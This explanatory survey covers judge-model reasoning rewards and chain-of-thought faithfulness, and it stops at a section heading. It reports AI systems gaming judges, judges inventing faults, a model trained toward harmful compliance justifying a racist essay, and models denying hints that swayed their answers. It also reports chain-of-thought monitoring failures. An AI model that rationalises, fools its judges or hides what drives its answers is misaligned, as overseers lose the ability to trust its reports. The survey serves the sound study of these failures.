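# Rewarding the Appearance of Good Reasoning: Do Judge Models Teach Language Models to Reason or to Rationalise?

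## What separates sound reasoning from rationalisation?

Most large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now write out intermediate steps before answering hard questions. These steps are called a chain of thought, and each written instance is a reasoning trace. Developers can reward a model for its traces as well as its answers. A second language model, the judge, reads each trace and answers a question such as "Is the reasoning logically consistent?" The judge's answer sets the reward, and training adjusts the model to earn higher rewards. A model trained this way may learn to write convincing justifications for answers it reached by some other route.

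### Training on answers

In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put eight worked examples into the prompt and did no training. The largest models of the day copied the format, writing out their steps, and solved more than twice as many problems from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Two of the control experiments bear on rationalisation. When the model gave its answer before the steps, accuracy was about the same as with no steps, and a row of dots in place of the steps did no better. So on average, the steps seem to have helped because of their content and because they came before the answer, though many individual traces may have done nothing.

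Since then, developers have moved from prompting to reinforcement learning. The model being trained, called the policy, attempts each problem several times. Each attempt receives a numerical reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring attempts more likely. An outcome reward depends only on whether the final answer is right. When software can check the answer, by comparing a number with a stored solution or running a program against test cases, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

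In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) rewarded its model R1-Zero for correct answers and for placing its reasoning between designated tags, but did not constrain the content of the reasoning. Single-attempt accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The developers left the content free because they suspected that human ideas of good reasoning would hold the model back. They also wanted to avoid reward hacking, in which a policy raises its reward without doing what its designers wanted to measure. They had seen this happen with neural reward models, which are networks that score outputs, as a judge does.

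An outcome reward depends only on whether the final answer is right. For each question, DeepSeek's algorithm drew 16 attempts, subtracted the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, and divided by the standard deviation. Suppose four attempts are right and score 1, while the other twelve score 0. The average is 0.25, and each right attempt gets a weight of about +1.7, each wrong one about −0.6. That weight applies to the whole attempt, including the reasoning trace. If one of the four right attempts reached its answer through a blunder, training reinforces the blunder as strongly as the three good derivations.

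### Why reward the reasoning as well

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, a later DeepSeek project, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) gave two reasons for judging more than a model's final answer. First, a model can reach a correct answer through flawed logic or a lucky error, so the answer is an unreliable guide to the reasoning. Second, some tasks, such as proofs, require a derivation and have no final answer to check. They report that models trained on final answers still often wrote invalid proofs and often accepted proofs with obvious flaws as valid.

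A false-positive solution has a correct answer but unsound reasoning. Wei and colleagues read 50 correct answers from a 137-billion-parameter Google model and found that only two had been reached by coincidence. False positives are a greater concern with harder problems and outcome rewards. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied a 4-billion-parameter model after outcome-reward training and sorted its false positives into six kinds. The most common, with 34 cases, was using an operation without checking that it was allowed, such as dividing by *x* without ruling out *x* = 0. In another 21 cases, the "Miracle Steps" of the title, the trace went through confused or invalid steps and then gave the correct expression without deriving it.

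Larger models still produced false positives. Mang and colleagues picked 32 problems on which every correct answer from the small model had been a false positive, and gave them to leading models of 2025. The false-positive rate was 4 in 29 for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 12 in 25 for its o4-mini. Because the researchers chose problems likely to produce false positives, these rates are a poor guide to how often they occur in everyday use.

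For tasks without an answer key, *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) proposed rewarding a policy based on a judge's answers to meta-questions. A meta-question must fit every problem in a dataset, as "Is the answer correct?" does but "Is the answer 5?" does not. The reward rises with the probability that the judge assigns to "Yes". Other designs give the judge a rubric, which is a list of explicit criteria, often written for a single problem. Any reward that depends on a judge's assessment of the trace is a reasoning reward.

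### Four properties of a trace

A reward for "good reasoning" could aim at any of at least four properties. A reasoning trace is plausible if it convinces a reader, sound if its steps are correct and support the conclusion, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its answer. The fourth property is causal use, the degree to which the model's answer depends on the trace.

The contrast between plausible and faithful explanations comes from Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), which discussed explanations of language software in general, before models routinely reasoned in text. They complained that researchers kept confusing the two. Researchers still do this. A survey in *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) found that about a quarter of papers centred on chain of thought explicitly treat the trace as a technique for interpreting the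 model.

A model can reach a correct answer through invalid reasoning. Mang and colleagues illustrate this with a well-known mistake in simplifying 16/64, where striking out the 6 on the top and the 6 on the bottom gives the correct answer, 1/4.

| How the model reached 1/4 | What the trace says | Plausible | Sound | Faithful | Causally used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It divided both numbers by 16 | 16 ÷ 16 = 1 and 64 ÷ 16 = 4, so 1/4 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
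| It recalled 1/4 from its training data, then wrote out a division | 16 ÷ 16 = 1 and 64 ÷ 16 = 4, so 1/4 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| It struck out the sixes | Cancel the 6s, which leaves 1/4 | To a careless reader | No | Yes | Yes |

The recalled answer and the calculated one come with identical text, so no reader who has only the trace, including a judge model, can tell them apart. The trace that cancels the sixes in 16/64 uses a bad method, but it is a faithful record because the answer did depend on that method. The method will eventually give a wrong answer, as it does for 12/24, where striking out the 2s gives 1/4 again instead of 1/2. A trace can be faithful even if the answer didn't depend on it. "I remember this fraction, it is 1/4" would be a true report of recall, but it would contain no argument to assess.

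Recall of this kind is plausible. Mang and colleagues had their 4-billion-parameter model answer competition problems without written steps and listed its 64 most likely answers. The list included the correct answer for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. It included the correct answer for 83% of problems that had produced Miracle Steps, against 63% for other false positives. Allowing 64 guesses is lenient, and the case for memorisation rests on ruling out other explanations, since nobody found the problems in the training data. Still, the model often had some access to the answer that did not depend on its written reasoning.

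Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) also reports a sound but unfaithful explanation. Researchers traced some of the computations inside one of the company's models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as it added 36 and 59. The model used two parallel paths, one estimating the rough size of the sum and the other working out its last digit. When the researchers asked how it had got 95, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1, which is valid arithmetic but appears not to be the method it used.

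Causal use does not guarantee faithfulness, because an answer can depend on the trace and also on factors the trace leaves out. For example, a model may need the trace to convert a patient's laboratory values into familiar units before it can make a diagnosis, while the patient's age then influences the diagnosis without being mentioned. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, found this pattern on a difficult diagnosis task. They looked at correct diagnoses that the model had less than a 1% chance of giving without a trace. By comparing prompts with and without a given detail, they estimated that the patient's sex had influenced at least 19% of these diagnoses and one clinical attribute at least 24%. The traces almost never mentioned either influence. They tested open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 4 families, including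 one with 8 billion parameters.

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, make a related distinction between reasoning traces that an outsider can follow to the same answer and traces that the model's answer depends on. A model's answer may not depend at all on a detailed, checkable trace, yet may depend strongly on a vague one that skips key steps.

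Jacovi and Goldberg conclude from their distinction between plausibility and faithfulness that people should not judge faithfulness at all. Someone who approves of an explanation has measured its plausibility. To rate its faithfulness, they would already need to know how the model works, in which case they would not need the explanation. Showing that explanations are useful does not show that they are faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with it, because the nicer-looking explanations accompany the right answers, but the highlights would reveal nothing about the model's reasoning. Similarly, a judge's score could track correct answers well without carrying any information about how the policy found them.

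The argument applies only partly to judge models. A competent judge can check the steps in a trace, which are written out in the case of a calculation, as well as register whether the trace sounds convincing. It can therefore assess soundness in a way that it cannot assess faithfulness, though a judge that checks badly will reward plausibility instead.

Faithfulness hardly matters for a sound proof. Mathematicians often guess a result and find the argument later, and the proof is no worse for it. Faithfulness matters when somebody relies on the trace for more than the conclusion. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a court judge who reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the attached explanation for the model's actual grounds. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case there. Developers face a lower-stakes version of this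 problem. If a model recalls an answer and adds a tidy division to justify it, the division gives no reason to expect the right answer on a new fraction. Jacovi and Goldberg also warn against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Any explanation simplifies the process it describes, so it is more useful to ask whether the explanation is faithful enough for its purpose.

### Rationalisation and motivated reasoning

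Post-hoc rationalisation means writing reasons for an answer that something else had already determined. Rentschler and Roberts call this "cheating", which they define as rationalising an answer instead of deriving it through logical processes. The reasons can still be good. If a model recalls the answer 1/4 and then writes out a correct division to support it, the result is both a rationalisation and a sound argument. The text alone determines whether the argument is sound, but whether it is a rationalisation depends on how the model reached the answer. This is also why Bürger and colleagues required diagnoses that the model could hardly ever give without a reasoning trace, since a model cannot rationalise an answer it did not already have.

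Motivated reasoning is reasoning steered towards a conclusion the reasoner already wants. The standard psychological account, Kunda's *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), distinguishes accuracy goals, where a person wants the right conclusion whatever it may be, from directional goals, where a person wants a particular one. Both kinds of goal influence which beliefs and strategies the person uses. Someone who wants to believe in their own academic future may recall past successes more readily than failures, and may build a theory of why their personality suits them to study. On Kunda's account, people who want a particular conclusion still try to construct a case that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and they give up the conclusion if they cannot. When they succeed, they have an "illusion of objectivity", because they do not notice that a different goal would have led them to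 different evidence.

A reward for persuasive traces could weaken that brake on wishful thinking, because it gives a model practice in building cases. A strict enough judge could strengthen it by rejecting every case that does not hold up. Some of the human evidence supports the second possibility. In studies that Kunda reviews, people who expected to justify their judgements to others relied less on first impressions and ethnic stereotypes. But these people had no stake in any particular conclusion, and the expectation helped only if it came before they saw the evidence. This suggests that a judge may not help a model whose answer is settled before its trace begins, though people and language models differ in too many ways for the comparison to prove anything.

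Kunda used "motivation" to mean a wish or preference about the outcome. Her idea can apply to a language model without assuming that it has wishes, as long as training has made one conclusion likely in advance and the model bends its written reasons to fit it. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, produced this effect in Llama 3 8B Instruct. They trained the model towards some behaviour, such as complying with harmful requests, and then gave it written principles that called for the opposite. As training went on, the model broke the principles more often and increasingly twisted them in its reasoning traces to justify what it was doing. In one trace, it defended writing a racist essay by claiming that the essay would make people angry, raise awareness and so help to combat racism.

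Howe and Carroll point out that a trace like this could be perfectly faithful and still mislead. Suppose the model gathered reasons to comply and passed over reasons to refuse. A faithful trace then lists only the reasons to comply, because the model never weighed the others. The reader takes the list for the result of an even-handed search and gives it more weight than it deserves.

A fully faithful trace would arguably reveal the steering too, and usage varies, since Anthropic classes its own example of motivated reasoning as unfaithful. Its researchers asked Claude for the cosine of a large number, which the model cannot easily compute, and gave it a hint about the answer. Claude sometimes worked backwards from the hint to find intermediate steps that would lead to that answer. The text presented these steps as a forward calculation, so the record was false. This finding calls for some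 caution because the researchers' tools capture only a fraction of the model's computation. Motivated reasoning can also come with a true record, so a reader cannot rule it out just by establishing that the record is true.

Asking whether judge rewards teach models to reason or to rationalise thus means asking both whether rewarding reasoning makes the text sounder and whether it makes the text a truer account of how the model reached its answer. A good enough judge could determine whether the reasoning is sound from the problem and the trace alone. Checking whether the account is true requires evidence from outside the text, such as what the model answers when someone cuts the trace short or plants a false hint in the prompt.

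## How does a judge's opinion become a reward?

A training algorithm needs a number for each solution, so the judge's opinion has to become a number. Rentschler and Roberts convert it in a few simple steps in Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation (RLME).

### From "YES" to a number

The policy writes a solution to a problem and puts its final answer in a marked box. A short program extracts the boxed answer. The judge then gets one prompt containing the problem, the whole solution, the extracted answer and a meta-question such as "Is the answer correct?", with instructions to respond only YES or NO. The prompt does not include the correct answer.

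A language model generates text by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). RLME takes the judge's probability for "YES" instead of having the judge write a response. This keeps information that a plain verdict would lose, since a judge might lean towards YES for two solutions but give one a probability of 0.95 and the other 0.55. The drawback is that the judge can't work through the problem in writing, so it has to do any checking as it reads.

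The reward is the natural logarithm of that probability. With several judges or several meta-questions, RLME takes a weighted sum:

r(x, y) = Σⱼ vⱼ Σₖ wₖ log pⱼₖ

Here *x* is the problem, *y* is the solution, and pⱼₖ is the probability that judge *j* gives to the desired response to question *k*. The weights wₖ and vⱼ set how much each question and each judge counts. People choose the questions and weights before training, which does not change them. In one experiment, Rentschler and Roberts added the question "Is the length of the solution between 200 and 500 characters?" and told the judge the character count. Solutions shrank to nearly half their former length, with no significant loss of accuracy.

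The logarithm of a probability is zero when the probability is 1 and falls without limit as the probability approaches zero. The same drop in probability therefore lowers the reward more when the probability is already low. A drop from 0.9 to 0.8 lowers a solution's reward by about 0.12, while a drop from 0.2 to 0.1 lowers it by 0.69. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives some support for using logarithms in a related setting, where the reward is based on the probability that the policy assigns to a known reference answer. It reports that raw probabilities failed as rewards for long answers, because the chance of reproducing the reference was close to zero, while log-probabilities worked for both short and long answers. A one-word "YES" is rarely that improbable, so the result is only loosely relevant to RLME.

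### Grading on a curve

As in DeepSeek's training of R1, what counts is how a reward compares with the group's average. RLME draws six solutions to each problem, and a solution's advantage is its reward minus that average. With a group of three, the arithmetic looks like this:

| Solution | Probability of "YES" | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | −0.105 | +0.93 |
| B | 0.5 | −0.693 | +0.34 |
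| C | 0.1 | −2.303 | −1.27 |

The average reward is −1.034. Solution B's reward is higher, so training makes B more likely, even though the judge gives it only a 50% chance of being correct. B has a positive advantage because the group's average is low. If the other two solutions were both rated 0.9, B's advantage would be −0.39, and training would make it less likely.

The logarithm contributes to this. If the rewards were raw probabilities, B's reward would equal the average of 0.5 and its advantage would be zero. With logarithms, a solution needs a probability of only about 0.36 to match the average, because one very poor solution lowers the average a lot.

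Only differences in reward within a group affect training. If the judge gives every solution the same score, all the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from that problem. A judge that is too strict does no harm if it is equally strict with every solution. Halving every probability in the table, for example, would lower every reward by 0.69 and leave the advantages unchanged. A bias does harm when it favours a feature that only some solutions have, such as a confident closing sentence.

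Suppose such a sentence raises the judge's probability of "YES" for solution C from 0.1 to 0.3. The reward for C rises by 1.10, whereas no change could raise the reward for solution A by more than 0.105. The policy can therefore gain most by raising the probability of "YES" for solutions the judge now rejects. It can do this by correcting the mistake or by hiding it, and both earn the same reward if they raise the probability equally.

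Training adjusts the policy's parameters to make every token of a solution more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, in proportion to the size of the advantage. As with an outcome reward, this includes the tokens in bad steps. Because the policy may have changed slightly since it wrote the solution, the algorithm multiplies the advantage by the ratio of the solution's current probability to its earlier one. It caps this ratio so that no single solution dominates the update.

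Unlike DeepSeek's algorithm for R1, RLME does not divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Rentschler and Roberts left this step out because it biases training according to a question's difficulty. Dividing would also amplify noise from a judge. If three solutions scored 0.90, 0.91 and 0.92, the division would turn those trivial differences into advantages of about −1.2, 0 and +1.2.

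### One question, no labels

In the baseline experiment, Rentschler and Roberts trained Qwen3-4B-Base, an open model with 4 billion parameters, on the word problems in GSM8K. The only meta-question was "Is the answer correct?", and the policy acted as its own judge. Accuracy rose from roughly 30% to over 90% in a short training run. Accuracy followed almost the same curve in a comparison run that used the same settings but took its rewards from the answer key. Each problem came up only once, so the policy could not have raised its score by memorising answers during training.

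A model with 30% accuracy marked its own work well enough to reach 90%. One explanation may be that checking a solution is easier than producing one. Another is that many of the early failures may have been failures of format, since an answer counted only if it was a bare integer in the final box. The judge was instructed to treat an answer it could not find as incorrect, so it could reward proper formatting without being good at mathematics. The accuracy curves don't separate these two effects. They also measure only answers, so they don't show whether the reasoning traces became sounder.

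An earlier paper, *Language Model Self-improvement by Reinforcement Learning Contemplation* (Pang, Wang and colleagues, 2023), had a model mark its own work, using a frozen copy of the policy as the judge. For reasoning problems, the judge assessed whether the answer was correct, and its verdict became a reward of 0 or 1. For translations and summaries, it gave a score from 1 to 10. The policies had only 80 million to 780 million parameters, and the method raised accuracy on reasoning tasks by 5.6%.

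Pang and colleagues also tested the assumption that checking an answer is easier than producing one. They asked a model to write a sentence using a few everyday concepts, such as a dog and a frisbee, and then to judge whether the sentence met the requirement. Models of every size they tried judged more accurately than they wrote. But checking a deduction is much harder than checking whether a sentence mentions a frisbee. When a model judged its answers to reasoning problems and tried again if it found fault, the gains were often tiny, such as from 30.9% to 31.1% on one task.

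### Does the choice of judge matter?

When a policy judges itself, the judge can be live, meaning that it updates with the policy during training, or frozen at its starting point. Pang and colleagues froze theirs to keep the rewards stable. Rentschler and Roberts found little difference between live and frozen judges on GSM8K, although a policy with a live judge could in principle learn to approve of its own mistakes.

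Rentschler and Roberts then varied the models. With a frozen Qwen3 judge, five policies of 1.5 to 4 billion parameters reached very different accuracies. With Qwen3 as the policy and different judges, the accuracies were closer together, though under two of the judges accuracy peaked and then began to fall, a first sign of the collapse that occurs with longer training. They take the smaller effect of the judge as further evidence that checking is easier than solving. However, they did not test every pairing of policy and judge, and school arithmetic is among the easiest kinds of reasoning to check.

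On tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically, the choice of judge seems to matter a lot. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) compared judges that reason before giving a score with judges that do not. A stronger "gold-standard" judge then rated the policies trained with each kind. It gave high ratings only to policies trained with reasoning judges, and even those policies earned them by learning to write outputs that fool judges. RLME's judges are the kind that did worse, because they answer "YES" without writing out any reasoning. Their success on GSM8K is therefore weak evidence that they could assess a legal argument or a research plan.

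### Combining the judge with an answer key

Where correct answers are available, developers can use both the answer key and the judge, most simply by adding the judge's score to the reward for a right answer. Li, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Judge Before Answer*, did this for a 7-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images. Some questions assumed something that the image contradicted, and the model had to notice. The reward had parts for the format, the answer and the reasoning. A judge assessed whether the reasoning was coherent, relevant and supportive of the answer, and flawed reasoning incurred a penalty. The model's overall score for recognising false premises rose from 75.9% to 79.5%. However, Li and colleagues had also fine-tuned the model on worked examples and did not train a version without the reasoning reward, so the judge's contribution is unknown. They also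 do not say how they weighted the three parts.

If the reward for reasoning is too generous, an elegant wrong answer could outscore a clumsy right one. Jamwal and Bhat (2026) ruled this out algebraically in *Structured Q&A Reasoning for Language Models*. They multiply the judge's score, which runs from −1 to +1, by a weight λ and add it to the rest of the reward. Without the judge, a correct answer in the required format earns at least 0.9 after penalties, and a wrong answer earns at most 0.1. With the judge, the worst such correct answer gets 0.9 − λ and the best wrong one gets 0.1 + λ, so the correct answer always scores higher if λ is below 0.4.

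The benefit was small. In tests on a 0.5-billion-parameter model, the best judge weight raised accuracy from 59.9% to 62.3% on an arithmetic puzzle and from 41.5% to 42.6% on GSM8K. The lowest weight slightly lowered GSM8K accuracy, and with a single training run per setting, differences this size could be chance. The guarantee also doesn't cover groups in which every solution is wrong. The answer key cannot distinguish between these solutions, so training can reinforce the one the judge scores highest.

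Multiplying the scores closes that gap. The table compares the methods in simplified form and omits format rewards. The RLME column assumes one question about the answer and one about the reasoning, each with a "YES" probability of 0.9 for good work and 0.1 for bad.

| Answer | Reasoning, according to the judge | Average of the two | Answer + 0.35 × judge's score | Product | RLME with two questions |
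|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Good | 1 | 1.35 | 1 | −0.21 |
| Right | Bad | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0 | −2.41 |
| Wrong | Good | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0 | −2.41 |
| Wrong | Bad | 0 | −0.35 | 0 | −4.61 |

When the reward is the product of the answer and reasoning scores, a response gets no reward if its answer is wrong or its reasoning is bad. The drawback is that a nearly correct derivation with a slip at the end gets no credit. In every other column, better-looking reasoning raises the reward even when the answer is wrong.

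Shu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *SAIL-RL*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on images and text with a reward based mainly on the product of three scores. These scores cover the answer, the reasoning, and whether the model correctly decided if the question needed reasoning at all. They call the product a logical AND gate, meaning that every part has to succeed, but flawed reasoning can still earn partial credit. The reasoning score is the average of three yes-or-no checks by a judge, covering logic, factual accuracy and whether the answer follows from the trace. A right answer whose trace fails only the logic check therefore keeps two-thirds of the product. Since the product makes up 90% of the reward and correct formatting the other 10%, this solution earns 0.7, compared with 1.0 for one that passes every check.

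The third check is also easy to pass, because the judge is instructed to ignore whether the reasoning is true. The instructions include an example that should pass: the sun is cold, cold things are blue, therefore the sun is blue. A false-positive solution can therefore pass this check, although the other two may still catch it.

Even with these gaps, multiplying the three scores worked better than averaging them. The product reached 49.4% on MathVision, a test of mathematics with images, compared with 46.1% for the average. On LogicVista, a test of visual logic, the product reached 63.8% and the average 60.7%. Rewarding only the answer gave 47.3% on MathVision and 61.4% on LogicVista, so averaging in the judge's score seems to have been slightly worse than using no judge, though the differences are only about a percentage point. Shu and colleagues blame reward hacking, since under an average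 the policy can make up for poor reasoning with a good answer score.

They also report that the product improved the reasoning. The traces' logic and factual scores kept rising during training, but levelled off when only the answer was rewarded. Under the answer-only reward, answers also became less consistent with the reasoning meant to support them. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the scores measure the same three qualities that the judge had been rewarding, so a policy that had merely learned to satisfy the judge would show the same improvement.

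Shu and colleagues also found that replacing the judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with GPT-5 or a 32-billion-parameter open model changed the MathVision result by at most a point. That fits the GSM8K finding that the choice of judge has a modest effect, at least when an answer key limits the damage a judge can do. Yes-or-no verdicts worked better than scores on a continuous scale, by 2 to 4 points. Shu and colleagues attribute this to judges being inconsistent about fine distinctions, such as 0.7 against 0.8. RLME's rewards are also continuous, but they may not share this problem because they come from the probability of a word instead of a number the judge chooses.

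### Judging the judge

A judge's written criticisms can also be rationalisations. Shao and colleagues encountered this problem when they built DeepSeekMath-V2, for which they wanted a judge that could read a mathematical proof, list its faults and score it 0, 0.5 or 1. Mathematicians scored a set of proofs, and the judge received a higher reward in training the closer its score was to theirs. It could therefore receive the full reward for a flawed proof by giving the right score and inventing faults. Such a critique resembles a false-positive solution because its verdict is correct but its reasons are wrong.

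Their remedy was a second judge, which they call a meta-verifier. It reads the problem, the proof and the first judge's criticisms, then checks whether the faults exist and whether they justify the first judge's score. They trained it on mathematicians' ratings of earlier criticisms. The first judge's new reward was the product of three terms, one each for following the format, giving the right score, and passing the second judge's check. On proofs held back from training, the average quality of the first judge's criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores stayed as accurate as before. But the second judge measured that quality, so the rise partly reflects the first judge's training to pass its check.

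The second judge checks only the faults that the first one reports. If the first judge finds a proof flawless, the second is instructed to accept that, even when the proof contains obvious errors. At first, the mathematicians' scores compensated for this, because a judge that overlooked a serious fault would get the score wrong. In the last two rounds of training, an automated procedure replaced the mathematicians. It ran the first judge many times on each proof and gave full marks only if no run turned up a fault that the second judge confirmed. Repeated runs make a missed fault less likely, but a fault that the first judge never notices will still go unpenalised.

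The policy that wrote the proofs also had to assess its own work. The proof's score made up 76% of its reward and the quality of its self-assessment 24%. A worthless proof with an accurate self-assessment could still earn 0.24, while the same proof rated as perfect earned nothing. With heavy test-time computation, the finished model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university mathematics competition on which the best human score was 90. Mathematicians marked those proofs, so the result does not depend on the judge that trained the model. It is good evidence that judge-based rewards can accompany sound reasoning, at least where steps are checkable and developers put this much work into the judge.

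### The reward depends only on the text

None of these rewards can distinguish between different computations that produce the same text, however good the judge is. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, define the reward as a function of the prompt and the tokens that the policy writes, not the computation inside the policy. The recalled and the calculated answers to 16/64 came with identical text, so the same judge gives them the same reward. A longer rubric or a better meta-question changes which texts score well, but it cannot separate two copies of the same text. Pan and colleagues also note that small changes in wording can shift a reward model's score substantially, so the same line of reasoning can earn different rewards when the policy phrases it differently.

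Such rewards still influence how a model reaches its answers, because two processes that give the same text for one problem usually give different texts for others. For example, a model can use division to convert a fraction it has never seen, but it can't recall the answer from memory. Over thousands of problems, the more reliable process produces more high-scoring solutions, and training strengthens whatever produced them.

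*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu et al., 2025) proves a version of this for outcome rewards. Suppose that 40% of a policy's traces are sound, and that sound traces reach the right answer 90% of the time and unsound ones 30% of the time. The average reward is 0.54. The usual normalisation, which subtracts this average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, gives sound traces an average advantage of +0.72 and unsound ones −0.48. Training therefore favours sound reasoning on average, even though some unsound traces also reach the right answer.

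The proof assumes large groups of solutions and a simplified update. Most importantly, it assumes that sound traces reach the right answer more often than unsound ones. Wen and colleagues argue that a model's initial training on text makes this likely. The assumption may fail when the model has memorised the answers, or when the prompt supplies them, as it does in one of RLME's experiments.

The same algebra works for any reward and any two ways of producing a solution. For example, the model could either derive an answer or justify one it already has, with the judge's approval as the reward. Training then favours whichever method earns more approval on average. That should be derivation if the problems are new to the model and the judge catches bad steps. If the judge is easily impressed, it may be justification, because a justification can be written entirely to sound right. If both methods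 produce the same texts on every training problem, the reward favours neither.

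## How can rationalisation be detected?

Rationalisation can't be reliably detected by reading a trace, so most tests change one thing, such as the prompt or the trace, and check whether this affects the answer as expected if the trace were a true account of the model's reasoning. Other tests examine the model's internal computation.

### Planting a hint

The simplest test is to ask a model the same question twice, once with a hint. Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, added text to prompts that pushed models towards a particular answer. When that answer was wrong, accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks, according to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), and the models wrote detailed arguments for their wrong answers without mentioning the added text. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes cases in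 which some later reasoning models wrote that they saw no hints in the question, although their answers depended on one.

Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, classify a model's responses to a hint by comparing its answers with and without the hint. If the hint points to option B, they call the response motivated when the model switches to B from another option, resistant when it keeps its own different answer, and aligned when it would have chosen B anyway. Motivated and aligned responses both end at B, often with similar traces, so only the run without the hint distinguishes them.

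Researchers tested three kinds of hint on open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The most effective was a planted earlier reply in which the model appeared to have already given the answer. An expert's supposed opinion was less effective, and a tag in the prompt labelling one option as correct was the least effective. Hints also changed answers to common-sense questions more often than answers to algebra problems, where a calculation can contradict the hint.

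If a hint changes a model's answer and the trace doesn't mention the hint, the trace has left out something that affected the answer. But models also change their answers by chance. Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, collected problems that a model of 7 or 8 billion parameters got wrong, hinted at the right answer, and kept the traces that switched to it without mentioning the hint. When they asked the same questions again without the hint, the models solved 59% of them. Many of those switches might therefore have happened without any hint, so a single pair of runs is weak evidence about a single trace. Mirtaheri and Belkin removed this randomness by always taking the model's most likely next token. Even then, an answer may change because of the prompt's different wording rather than the hint's content.

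*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a trace can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, the hint might lead the model to consider a relevant fact, which the trace then reports and the answer depends on.

A negative result proves little, because a model that ignores a professor's opinion may still be following some other cue that nobody planted. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) makes this point about the research as a whole, which mostly plants one known cue and measures one behaviour chosen in advance.

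### Reversing the question

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) used a test that needs no hint. They asked models "Is X bigger than Y?" and, separately, "Is Y bigger than X?" A model that answers "yes" to both or "no" to both contradicts itself.

One pair compared the Ajay River in India with Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. When asked whether the river is south of the salt flat, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash compared their hemispheres and correctly answered no in 198 of 200 attempts. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it incorrectly answered no in 126 of 200. In one of those attempts, it ignored the hemispheres and argued that "south of" has no meaningful sense for places on different continents. Each trace looks reasonable on its own, so a reader would have to compare the two to notice the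 inconsistency.

Arcuschin and colleagues built 4,834 such pairs and drew ten responses to each question. They counted a pair as unfaithful only if it met three conditions:

- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- Its answers to similar questions leaned towards "yes" or "no" by at least 5%.
- The question it did worse on was the one whose correct answer went against that lean.

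Among 15 leading models of the time, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate of unfaithful pairs, at 13.49%, followed by Claude 3.5 Haiku at 7.42%. DeepSeek-R1 had 0.37% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.14%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had two unfaithful pairs, or 0.04%, when allowed to reason briefly. When allowed to reason for much longer, its rate was slightly higher, because it made up grounds for answering questions that it had previously declined for lack of information.

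The rates depend on how well the questions are written. In earlier versions of the study, they ranged from 3.2% to 19.6%, and they fell when the researchers removed more of the ambiguous questions. Some of the apparent rationalisation was presumably a sensible response to ambiguous questions.

Another possible explanation is that rewording a question changes which facts the model recalls, and the model then reasons honestly from those facts. This could account for many of the cases, since in the typical model about half of the unfaithful pairs differed only in the facts cited, such as two release dates for the same film. But in about 18% of pairs the facts stayed the same and only the argument changed, which different recall cannot explain. The researchers could also partly predict a model's lean towards "yes" or "no" from its internal activations before it had written anything.

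The test detects rationalisation only when a model favours a type of answer and finds reasons for it. It misses a model that consistently recalls the right answer and then invents a derivation, because such a model never contradicts itself.

Arcuschin and colleagues therefore used a different method for hard mathematics. They asked models to solve problems from the Putnam competition, looked for correct answers that rested on an illogical step, and then asked about that step in a fresh conversation. In one case, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to find every positive whole number *n* for which 2*a*ⁿ + 3*b*ⁿ = 4*c*ⁿ has solutions in positive whole numbers. It found a solution for *n* = 1, tried a single example for *n* = 2, said it had examined the constraints carefully, and concluded that no other *n* works. The conclusion is correct, but in the fresh conversation the same model judged that step invalid.

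The inference is that the model could not have relied on a step it can identify as invalid, so its answer came from somewhere else. This is weaker evidence than a contradiction, because a model may overlook a mistake that it would spot if the step were pointed out, as people often do with their own drafts. However, the shortcuts were not random slips, since when models redid problems on which a shortcut had been confirmed, another appeared 65% of the time, against 18.8% for problems in general.

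### Cutting the trace short

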